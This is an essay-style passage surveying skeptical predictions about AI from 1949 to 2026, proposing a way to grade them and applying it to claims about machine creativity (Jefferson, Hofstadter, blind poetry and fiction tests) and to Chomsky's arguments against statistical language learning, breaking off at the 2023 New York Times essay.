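# Skeptical predictions about artificial intelligence, 1949 to 2026

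## What counts as a skeptical prediction and how to grade one

A skeptical prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that machines will never do something, or will not do it before a stated or implied time. Critics have made such predictions since the first electronic computers, on subjects including sonnets, chess, translation, mathematical proof, driving and human-level AI, meaning a machine able to do the full range of human mental work. Many of these critics were responding to someone who had just promised the opposite.

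One such promise dates from 14 November 1957, when Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave an address he had prepared with Allen Newell at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In the printed text, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) gave the field ten years to reach four goals. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about their characteristics.

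Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He found a pattern of early success followed by stagnation and concluded that "the boundary is near". He argued that significant progress in chess, or in translating ordinary language, would require an entirely different kind of computer from the digital one.

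Simon and Newell expected a computer to beat the world chess champion sooner than one did. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. Dreyfus was wrong about where the limits of digital computers lay, since Deep Blue was a digital computer and so are the machines that translate today.

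Neither side conceded much. In an email exchange about the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment. According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert 1968), Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. The sentence alone supports him, because it describes only the programs of 1965. But he did make a prediction elsewhere in his 1965 paper, when he argued from the weakness of those programs to a limit on all digital computers.

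### Symbolic AI, machine learning and language models

Simon, Newell and Dreyfus were arguing about symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1980s, in which programs work by explicit rules and symbols written by people. A symbolic chess program lists the legal moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, then scores the final positions with a formula its programmer chose. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 30 in chess and 7 in checkers, so looking six moves ahead produces 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences in chess and roughly 118,000 in checkers. Programmers therefore added heuristics, rules of thumb for discarding moves that look unpromising. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw used heuristics in the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard treatise on logic.

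Machine learning sets a program's behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. It is nearly as old as symbolic AI; Arthur Samuel's checkers program had a learning routine in the 1950s. Most of today's systems use one form of it, the neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes on the result. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After repeating this over a very large number of examples, a network can learn to recognise a face without anyone writing down a rule for it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks to the early 1950s, when computer pioneers already held "two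 opposed visions" of what the machines could be.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in a passage as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, a program repeatedly chooses a token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers train the model further to follow instructions. They may also connect it to tools such as a web browser to make an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps.

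### Four kinds of claim

An *impossibility claim* is a prediction that no machine, or no digital computer, will ever do a given task. Dreyfus made one about riddles and natural-language translation. His table of intelligent activities lists "None" as the kind of program that could handle them. A single genuine success, by any method and in any year, refutes such a claim, but repeated failures can't prove it.

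A *method-bound claim* is a prediction that one approach will not do the task, though others might. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, early pattern-recognition researchers whom Dreyfus quotes, complained that no current program could generate the features it used to tell shapes apart. People had to supply them, so the programmers' ingenuity would forever limit the programs. A neural network that learns its features from examples does not refute this claim, because it uses a different approach. A program would refute it only if it went beyond the features people had given it.

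Selfridge and Neisser also made a *precondition claim*, a prediction that a machine cannot do task A until it also has ability B. They suspected that mechanical problem-solving would yield only "isolated technical triumphs" until programs could perceive patterns. Only a machine that solves many sorts of problems but still cannot perceive patterns would be a counterexample. A machine that acquires both abilities would fit their prediction.

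A *dated claim* is tied to a year, and it is the only kind that can come true on a known day. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the field was still a long way from the important theorem due by 1967, in effect predicting that it would not arrive on time. A computer proof in 1966 would have refuted him, but one in 1968 would not have affected his claim.

An author can make several kinds of claims in a few pages, and each kind needs its own grade. On the chess championship, Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon and Newell's deadline but wrong about digital computers.

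### When a machine "can" do a task

A machine may do a task once, fairly often, or so reliably that people can stop checking. Critics usually don't say which of these they are ruling out.

For some tasks, one demonstration is enough. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove a new and important theorem, so a single proof could have fulfilled the prediction, but both conditions need checking. W. Ross Ashby, a prominent cyberneticist, announced that a geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had overlooked. It proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, an early exercise in school geometry, and Dreyfus found the proof credited to Pappus, around AD 300.

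A successful demonstration can also be luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a given model solves them. When that probability is near zero, success is a statistical impossibility. Above a chosen threshold the model solves the task reliably, and in between its results are erratic. If a model succeeds at a task one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A developer who shows only that success has given little evidence of how the next attempt will go. This matters a great deal for driving but hardly at all for a theorem, because a valid proof stays valid whatever came before it.

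Average scores correct for luck but can hide how consistently an agent performs on each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running an agent several times on each task, taking its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents that each succeed half the time can have very different consistency scores. If one always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, every p is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, every p is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. Only the first could be trusted with half the work. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They used only two benchmarks, and stronger models have appeared since, but the distinction between average success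 and consistency does not depend on their finding.

Philosophers have tried to combine these considerations in one definition. Harding and Sharadin, cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), hold that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026) draws out the further condition that the success must not be a coincidence, which excludes a model that has memorised the answers. Both conditions rest on the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its display on one occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this distinction with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails from anxiety.

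A model, like the anxious student, can fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability, which matters because critics often cite a failed test as proof of a limit. For example, LLMs have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake seems to be more a problem of perception than of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in an experiment may also get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. If a machine keeps failing the task the critic named under fair conditions, the failures still count as evidence for the critic's claim.

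The standard of evidence should come from the critic's own words. If the critic said that no machine would produce a certain thing, one verified example refutes the claim. Refuting a claim that machines will not play games, translate or diagnose requires them to perform, on average, as well as a competent person. Refuting a claim that they will not take over a job requires reliable use. Machines should be compared with ordinary people unless the critic asked for more. Dreyfus objected that a machine picking racehorses would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that the same is true of any man who is not superhumanly quick-witted and well-informed.

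### The grades

Four grades cover the outcomes.

- *Overtaken*: a machine has done what the critic ruled out, to the standard that the wording sets.
- *Right about the method but wrong about the goal*: the approach that the critic attacked did fail, but the critic concluded that the goal itself was out of reach, and another approach reached it. A critic who attacked only the method, and left the goal open, made no such mistake.
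- *Standing*: no machine has yet done the thing. For an impossibility claim this grade is provisional. For a dated claim whose year has passed it is final.
- *Untestable as worded*: nobody can say what observation would count against the claim.

Suppose a critic wrote in 1970 that no computer will ever set a good cryptic crossword. The words "no computer" and "ever" make this an impossibility claim. To grade it, we need a test for "good" that is chosen before anyone looks at the results and is close to what readers in 1970 would have accepted. For example, a puzzle could count as good if a newspaper's crossword editor accepts it without knowing who or what set it. One such puzzle set by a computer would prove the prediction wrong, because the critic said that no computer would ever set even one.

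Now suppose the following record. In 2012 a program trained on old puzzles produces 300 crosswords, and the editor accepts one. By 2026 the editor accepts six in ten puzzles from a neural network and nine in ten from professional setters. The network's rejected puzzles contain clues with no valid answer, and the network does not flag them. The editor has never accepted a puzzle from a program built on hand-written rules. On this record, the one puzzle accepted in 2012 proved the critic's claim false. Small changes to the claim's wording would have changed the grade.

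| What the critic wrote in 1970 | Kind of claim | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No computer will ever set a good cryptic crossword | Impossibility | Overtaken |
| No computer will ever set them as dependably as a professional | Impossibility | Standing |
| Hand-written rules will never produce one | Method-bound | Standing |
| Hand-written rules will never produce one, so no computer will | Method-bound, with an impossibility claim drawn from it | Right about the method but wrong about the goal |
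| No computer will set one before 2000 | Dated | Standing, for good |
| No computer will set one until it truly understands the world | Precondition | Untestable, unless the critic gives a test of understanding |

Real predictions are rarely worded clearly enough to grade easily. Papert noticed that Dreyfus had ruled out "significant developments" in computer chess without saying what would be significant. If Greenblatt's program qualified, Dreyfus was wrong. If it did not, because it merely played creditable tournament chess, then the "near" boundary was beyond the reach of most human players and the warning lost its force. The optimists' wording was also flawed. An article that JF Ptak Science Books (2011) excerpted dismissed the forecast of a machine chess champion as fatuous, because a cyclist would also win the Olympic footraces if the rules allowed bicycles. Simon and Newell had guarded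 against this objection by making an exception in case the rules barred computers. Taken literally, though, that exception meant a ban in 1966 would have saved the prediction however badly the programs played. The forecast is better read as a claim about playing strength, and on that reading it failed.

### Forecasts and claims about inner experience

"No machine will write good music" is a loose forecast. Simon and Newell showed how to make it more precise by using critics' acceptance as the test. People can disagree about whether critics judge music well and still agree on what the critics said.

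The prediction "No machine will feel what it writes" cannot currently be graded by observing a machine's behaviour. If a program wrote a requiem that moved an audience to tears, a person who held this view would have no reason to give it up. A clumsy requiem would not support the view either, since plenty of people feel deeply and compose badly. The claim may be true, and a settled theory of consciousness might one day provide a test.

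Dreyfus and Papert both kept the question of machines' inner life out of their dispute. Dreyfus set aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious, and asked how far a digital computer could be programmed to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. Papert warned that discussions of whether a mechanical secretary was feasible kept turning into discussions of whether it would have an inner life like ours. This shift is easiest to miss when one sentence combines claims about performance and inner life, as in a prediction that no machine will write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Judges can grade the sonnet, but the clause about emotions is untestable as worded.

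## Predictions that machines would not create art, music or literature, from 1949

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, gave a lecture in London called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Newspapers were calling the new computers "electronic brains", and Jefferson said he would accept the comparison only if a machine could produce a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", not by "the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. *The Times* reported the lecture the next day under the headline "No mind for mechanical man".

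A reporter asked the university's Computing Laboratory for a reply and got one from Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the idea of a universal computing machine in 1936. *Can machines think?* by Gonçalves reconstructs the exchange. Turing saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He did not think one could "even draw the line about sonnets", though he added that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The *British Medical Journal*, which printed the lecture two weeks later, assumed in an editorial that he was not entirely serious.

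Judges can assess only the part of Jefferson's demand that concerns the work itself. He asserted that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fuse, but he discounted the obvious evidence of feeling in advance by calling it an easy contrivance for a machine to "artificially signal" it. His assertion is therefore untestable as worded.

Jefferson's phrase about the chance fall of symbols suggests that he could imagine a machine producing a sonnet without meaning anything by it, and he never wrote that no machine would. But Turing took him to be saying that machines could not write sonnets, and many people since have said so. That claim has been overtaken, because it sets no standard of quality and chatbots now write sonnets on request. The remaining position is that a machine cannot appreciate a sonnet. James Rovira took it in *Turing's shadow and foretaste*, an exchange between McGann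 and Rovira (2021) on a humanities mailing list, where he held that Turing was right that a machine could write a sonnet but "completely deluded" in thinking that one could appreciate it.

### Turing's replies to Jefferson and Lovelace

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered Jefferson at greater length. The paper introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing imagined a machine facing an oral examination on its own sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's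 day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy contrivance. He argued that anyone who still demanded proof of feeling would also have to doubt other people's minds, since we never feel their thoughts and rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

This is a good test of whether a machine understands its poem, but it does not answer Jefferson's claim about feeling, and Turing admitted that he saw some mystery in consciousness. According to Gonçalves, Turing marked Jefferson's demand for sonnets in pencil in his copy of the lecture, and the passage helped persuade him to replace chess with conversation as his proposed test of machine intelligence.

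Turing also discussed an older doubt. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes to her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, quoted the remark in 1949 to support his campaign against the term "electronic brain".

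Yet in her notes to the *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, by Menabrea and Lovelace, Lovelace suggested that the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone first found a way to express the relations between pitched sounds as operations it could carry out. The two remarks are compatible because the engine would produce the music, while the originality would belong to whoever had worked out the rules.

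Turing had several answers to the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be sure that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed that a teacher planted. He also said that machines often surprised him, because people do not see every consequence of the instructions they give. Neither answer settles much. Dice surprise people too, and critics can always say, as Turing expected, that the creative part was noticing the surprise.

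Turing's better answer was that machines could learn. Hartree had allowed for this possibility in the same passage, though he denied that any machine of the time could do so, and Turing had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". Lovelace's remark applies less well to a neural network than to a program that follows rules its author understands. Nobody can write down the rules for prose in the manner of the novelist Han Kang and order a machine to follow them, but developers can train a model on her books. Whether the result is "really new" depends on how much novelty the critic requires, which critics rarely specify.

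Turing thought that most predictions of this sort came from unconscious induction. People had seen thousands of machines, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and they assumed that all machines must have these defects. He attributed many of the defects to the machines' small memories.

### Hofstadter, Cope and the imitation of Bach

Thirty years after Jefferson's lecture, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and amateur composer, predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that music programs would produce "no new kinds of beauty" for a long time, a forecast he quoted a quarter of a century later in *Sounds Like Bach*. He had heard people suggest that a mass-produced, twenty-dollar "music box" might soon turn out the pieces that Chopin or Bach would have written had they lived longer, and he called the idea grotesque and shameful. He argued in the 1979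 book that a program that could compose like them would first have to make its own way through the world and feel what it went through. This precondition resembles Jefferson's demand for felt emotion, but Hofstadter's claim can be proved wrong because he tied the feeling to music that people can hear.

By the 1980s, David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was writing the program that would test this prediction, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). Cope fed it scores by one composer, and it cut them into short fragments, tracked each fragment's function and what it led to, and joined fragments into new pieces in ways that preserved the composer's habits. The program had no life experience. In May 1996 Cope and Hofstadter took part in a symposium, announced by UC Santa Cruz (1996), on whether computers can compose.

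The best-known listening test took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. A pianist played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience voted that EMI's piece was the real Bach and Larson's was the computer's. One vote on three pieces can't show how often EMI would succeed, and Cope decided which of its pieces the public heard. But Hofstadter had said that a program without a life could not do this at all, and even one good imitation is strong evidence against that claim.

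In an essay about the music-composing program EMI, Hofstadter (2001) admitted that he had also been wrong about chess, but music troubled him more. He considered whether Chopin, or music, or the human mind might be shallower than he had believed. In *Sounds Like Bach* he wrote that the day when music is reduced to "syntactic pattern and pattern alone" would be a very dark one. By 2023 he had gone further, telling interviewers that large language models had undermined some of his deepest beliefs about the distance between minds and machines, and that the prospect frightened him.

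Of his three claims from 1979, EMI contradicted only the one about preconditions, at least for short pieces that a general audience hears once. The "music box" forecast was about what would happen "soon", so a program on a professor's computer nearly twenty years later is weak evidence against it. EMI didn't contradict the remark about new kinds of beauty either, because the program worked entirely in styles that people had invented.

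### Blind tests of poetry and fiction

Simon and Newell proposed in 1957 to let critics decide whether a computer's music had aesthetic value. Blind tests apply the same idea to literature, without telling the judges who wrote each text.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a widely reported test of whether readers could tell a chatbot's poems from human ones. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 participants each read ten poems, five by a randomly assigned poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. The poets ranged from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. Readers did slightly worse than chance, so they leaned towards taking the chatbot's poems for human ones. In a second experiment, readers said they liked ChatGPT's poems more.

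Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis 2024), which disputes what this showed about the poems. The readers were not experts, and a poetry professor interviewed for the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* suggested that the result might be a matter of taste. Readers who read T. S. Eliot for the first time in an online survey may well prefer a poem they can understand at once. The experiment refutes the claim that ordinary readers will always notice the difference, but not a critic's claim that good judges would.

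A later experiment used trained judges to examine that question in fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard American postgraduate degree in creative writing. They asked these writers and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers then compared one human and one machine excerpt, without labels, and chose the better imitation and the better writing. The judges were 28 MFA-trained readers, who never rated their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

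The models competed under two conditions. In the first, the researchers gave them a prompt with instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability p, the machine's odds of being chosen are p/(1 − p) and the human's are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))², so the odds ratio is the square of the machine's odds. For writing quality, the trained readers' ratio was 0.13 when the models worked from a prompt. The researchers describe ratios of this size as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but the readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the machine's. The table gives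 the machine's share of choices. The prompted figures are approximate conversions from the odds ratios, and the fine-tuned figures are the researchers' own estimates.

| Machine's excerpt chosen for | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned ChatGPT | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned ChatGPT | 58% | 70% |

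When the models had only a prompt, trained readers, who were best placed to judge, preferred the human writing, while general readers slightly preferred the models'. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing. The trained readers' preference on quality is modest, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%, but it is enough for human parity, which means that judges rate the machine's work as no worse than competent human work on a given test.

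Fine-tuning seems to have helped partly by removing habits that trained readers disliked. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers liked a passage less the more machine-like the detector rated it, and clichés and similar features of style accounted for about a sixth of that effect. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, had complained that ChatGPT's voice was "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". She was describing a product that its developers had trained to be an agreeable assistant. Prompting such an assistant did not produce good prose, but it was wrong to conclude that language models could not write well, at least for a page or so.

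### Objections to the tests

The complaint about untrained judges is a strong objection to the poetry experiment but a much weaker one to the fiction experiment. General readers of the fiction barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement about quality was 0.08 for prompted excerpts and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones. The trained readers reached 0.41 and 0.67. So the trained readers, who had firmly rejected the prompted excerpts but preferred the fine-tuned ones, were applying a fairly consistent standard. However, a degree in creative writing does not make someone a major critic, and there were only 28 trained readers.

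The human competitors were also at an unusual disadvantage because they had to imitate another writer. A young novelist may imitate Rushdie poorly but write excellently in her own style, and the experiment measured only the imitation. It also did not compare the machine's writing with Rushdie's own. The poetry experiment did compare the machine's work with that of famous authors, but its judges were people who mostly do not read them.

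A further difficulty is that the fine-tuned model learned its voice by imitating a writer who had spent decades developing it. Turing's remark about teaching partly answers this. Human writers also learn by imitation, and the excerpts were new text on subjects the researchers had specified. But a human apprentice sometimes develops a style that nobody had before. These experiments rewarded closeness to an existing style, so they could not have detected a new one. Hofstadter's doubt about new kinds of beauty will remain open until somebody proposes a way to recognise them.

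Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer, made a different argument in the *New Yorker* in 2024. He wrote that art results from a great many choices. Someone who writes a story makes a choice with nearly every word, while someone who types a short prompt makes very few, and the program fills in the rest by averaging or copying what other writers chose. Chiang accepted that an artist might make enough choices with such a program to produce art, but he thought companies were selling a way to get the result without the effort.

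Chiang's claim was mainly about what counts as art, so it is not answered by the fact that a reader's judgment of a page's quality does not depend on how many decisions went into it. A stronger reply is that the model does select each word, and that training on an author's complete works gives it far more information than a short prompt does. Chiang would say that selecting a word without intending anything by it is not choosing. That returns the argument to Jefferson's thoughts and emotions, and no blind test will settle it. If Chiang's claim is instead that a short prompt to an ordinary chatbot yields dull prose, the trained readers' verdict on the models of 2024 supports him.

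The main limitation of the result is that the excerpts are short. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that 450 words are enough to show the voice and quality a writer must sustain throughout a book, but they are not enough to show whether the writer can sustain them, or build a plot and bring it to a satisfying end. The researchers acknowledge that, as of 2025, a language model could not maintain coherence, theme and plot over many thousands of words on its own. Companies such as Sudowrite help customers assemble whole books from generated passages, with a person directing the process. The researchers put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of text at $81 per author, but this excludes the human work of turning the text into a publishable novel.

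None of these experiments had a machine attempt a long novel without human direction, so they do not disprove the prediction that no machine will write one of recognised merit. Chakrabarty and colleagues say it is "merely a matter of time" before models can manage long narratives, but they give no date.

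## Linguists' predictions that statistical learning could not produce human language, from 1957

In 1948, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, modelled text as a chain in which each word depends on the few words before it. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, rejected that model of language in *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

Chomsky compared two strings, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They read it aloud with normal intonation and remember it easily, whereas they read the second like a list of unrelated words. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He inferred that they would be equally "remote" from English in any statistical model, and he concluded that probabilistic models gave "no particular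 insight into some of the basic problems of syntactic structure". In a footnote, he did not rule out a better link between statistics and grammar, but said every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

Chomsky also had a mathematical argument. "If" calls for a later "then", "either" calls for a later "or", and a speaker can put a whole sentence between the two words, including another sentence of the same kind. A machine that produces words from left to right with a fixed number of internal states can't keep track of all the unfinished pairs once the nesting is deep enough, so it can't produce all the grammatical sentences of English and no others. The argument is sound, and strictly it covers an LLM that reads at most a fixed number of tokens, since there are only finitely many passages of that length. Such an LLM can still write English because people seldom nest sentences more than a few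 deep. Chomsky saw that a limit on nesting would make such a grammar possible, but he expected it to be so complex as to be "of little use or interest", whereas many people find LLMs useful despite their complexity.

Chomsky's argument about theories of grammar implies that a program that learns only from the statistics of text will never be able to tell a new grammatical sentence from a scrambled one, though he made no explicit forecast about machines. The implied claim is limited to programs that learn this way and leaves open what a program with a built-in grammar could do.

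### Why the two strings need not score the same

The simplest statistical model counts pairs of neighbouring words. It estimates the probability of "green" after "colorless" by dividing the number of times "colorless green" occurs in its training text by the number of times "colorless" occurs. To get the probability of a whole sentence, it multiplies the probability of the first word by the probability of each later word given the one before. If "colorless green" never occurs in the text, the model assigns the sentence a probability of zero. It also assigns zero to the scrambled string if "furiously sleep" never occurs.

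A model like this gives zero probability to any word pair it has not seen, so it predicts new text badly. Smoothing gives unseen pairs a little probability, for instance by adding one to every count. Suppose the model knows 50,000 words and has seen "colorless" 1,000 times, but never followed by "green". Adding one raises the estimate from zero to 1/(1,000 + 50,000), or about 0.00002. Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that a smoothing method due to Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had appeared in print in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

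Smoothing removes the zeros, but if none of the word pairs has ever occurred, adding one to every count says almost nothing about which string is grammatical. Pereira, who worked at AT&T, therefore gave his model 16 hidden classes. The model uses the current word to estimate the class, and the class to estimate the next word:

p(next word | current word) = Σ p(class | current word) × p(next word | class), summed over the classes.

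The program learns the classes from the training text. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make that text more probable, and words that appear in similar surroundings come to share classes. A model trained on text containing "green cars" and "new ideas" can then give "green ideas" a reasonable probability, even if that phrase never appeared in the text. The classes also reduce the number of probabilities the model needs for a 50,000-word vocabulary from 2.5 billion to about 1.6 million.

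After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the scrambled one. Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, repeated the test in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* with a cruder model that had smoothing but no classes. He used only books from 1800 to 1954, to keep Chomsky's famous sentence out of the data, and still got a ratio of about 10,000. He also found that, contrary to Chomsky's assumption, every pair of adjacent words in the strings had appeared in print, so his model had some real counts to use.

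Either result refutes the claim that *any* statistical model must rank the strings equally, and both models were simple. The results don't show that probability and grammaticality are the same. Chomsky had also written that if we ranked strings of a given length by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would appear throughout the list, and a single pair of strings can't refute that.

In 1969 Chomsky went further, calling the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless" notion "under any known interpretation of this term", in a passage that Norvig quotes. As a forecast about machines, the remark has not held up. Speech recognisers and translation programs came to depend on ranking sentences by probability, and an LLM computes the probability of a text token by token. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) offers a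 more charitable reading, in which Chomsky's target was a "narrowly Humean" theory where a learner knows only the sentences it has already met. On this reading, he meant that a probability model also needs a theory of induction, a principled way to get from those sentences to new ones. He was right about that, and smoothing and hidden classes are two such ways.

### Gold's theorem and what a learner can get from examples

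Chomsky's best-known argument, called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is that children end up knowing rules that the language they hear does not seem to determine. They hear only a limited sample, and nobody gives them lists of ungrammatical sentences. He concluded that children are born with a universal grammar, a mental structure specific to language that limits which languages they can learn. The argument implies that a program with no built-in grammar will not learn one from text, or at least not from as little language as a child hears.

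Supporters of the argument often cited a theorem that E. M. Gold proved in 1967. Norvig explains it as a game. A chooser secretly picks one language from an infinite set and reads out sentences from it. A guesser listens, and must eventually be able to tell whether any new sentence belongs to the language. Gold proved that if the set consists of the languages of context-free grammars, which build sentences by putting phrases inside phrases, no strategy can guarantee that the guesser will get every answer right, however long she listens.

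Suppose that one language allows "very" at most once before "good", another at most twice, another at most three times, and so on, and that one more language allows any number. The guesser hears only correct sentences, and so far she has heard at most five in a row. If she settles on the unlimited language and the true limit is five, no later sentence will correct her, because every sentence she hears will fit her guess. If she always assumes the lowest limit that fits, she will never arrive at the unlimited language when that is the right one.

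Gold's theorem applies to a learner that must succeed on every language in the set, without a single error, even when the sentences are chosen to mislead it. Parents' speech and ordinary text are not chosen that way. If sentences turn up at fairly steady rates, the absence of a sentence is evidence that the language doesn't allow it. After a million sentences without a sixth "very", a limit of five is more likely than a higher limit or none. J. J. Horning proved in 1969 that a learner who uses probabilities can identify context-free grammars to within as small an error as one likes, provided the grammars' rules have probabilities attached. A language model is a probabilistic learner and doesn't have to be perfect, so Gold's theorem does not rule out its learning a human language.

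Horning's result did not show that learning would work in practice either. Pereira notes that it gave no way to work out how much language a learner would need to hear, and that finding a good grammar can take an impractical amount of computation even when the examples contain enough information. LLMs showed that such learning could work in practice by learning to write grammatical English from text, with no built-in rules of grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says that they "plausibly undermine" the strong claim that such learning is impossible in principle. They don't undermine the weaker claim about learning from the amount of language a child hears, because developers usually train them on vastly more text than that.

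### Chomsky and Norvig, 2011

At a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models. Chomsky answered that there had been some successes but a lot of failures. He said researchers counted a model as successful if it approximated unanalysed data, a notion of success he called "novel in the history of science".

In his essay replying to Chomsky, Norvig agreed that engineering success does not prove a scientific theory, that people have some innate capacity for language, and that nobody can understand a model by looking at billions of separate numbers. But he thought Chomsky prized simple rules even when they were inaccurate, such as the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In counts from a trillion words of text, "I before E" alone is right about 79% of the time and the full rule only about 75%, because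 of words like "science" and "society". Norvig said a large table of letter sequences would be more accurate still, but admitted it would give no concise insight into spelling. He argued that other statistical models do give insight, such as the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume while ignoring what each molecule does.

*Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, largely sided with Norvig. Even then, Norvig had much the stronger case on the narrow question of whether statistical models worked, since statistical methods already dominated speech recognition and machine translation. But Chomsky wanted a theory of why languages have the grammars they have, and a more accurate speech recogniser would not have given him one.

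### The example sentences of 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published an essay in the *New York Times*, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They granted that such programs produce "seemingly humanlike language and thought" but said they had "ineradicable defects".

Their test case was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that there is no point in talking to John. They wrote that a program "may well" interpret it to mean that John refuses to talk to other people. The program might generalize from pairs such as "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the shorter sentence means that John ate something or other. By the same pattern, removing "Bill" from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" should give a sentence that means John is too stubborn to talk to somebody or other.

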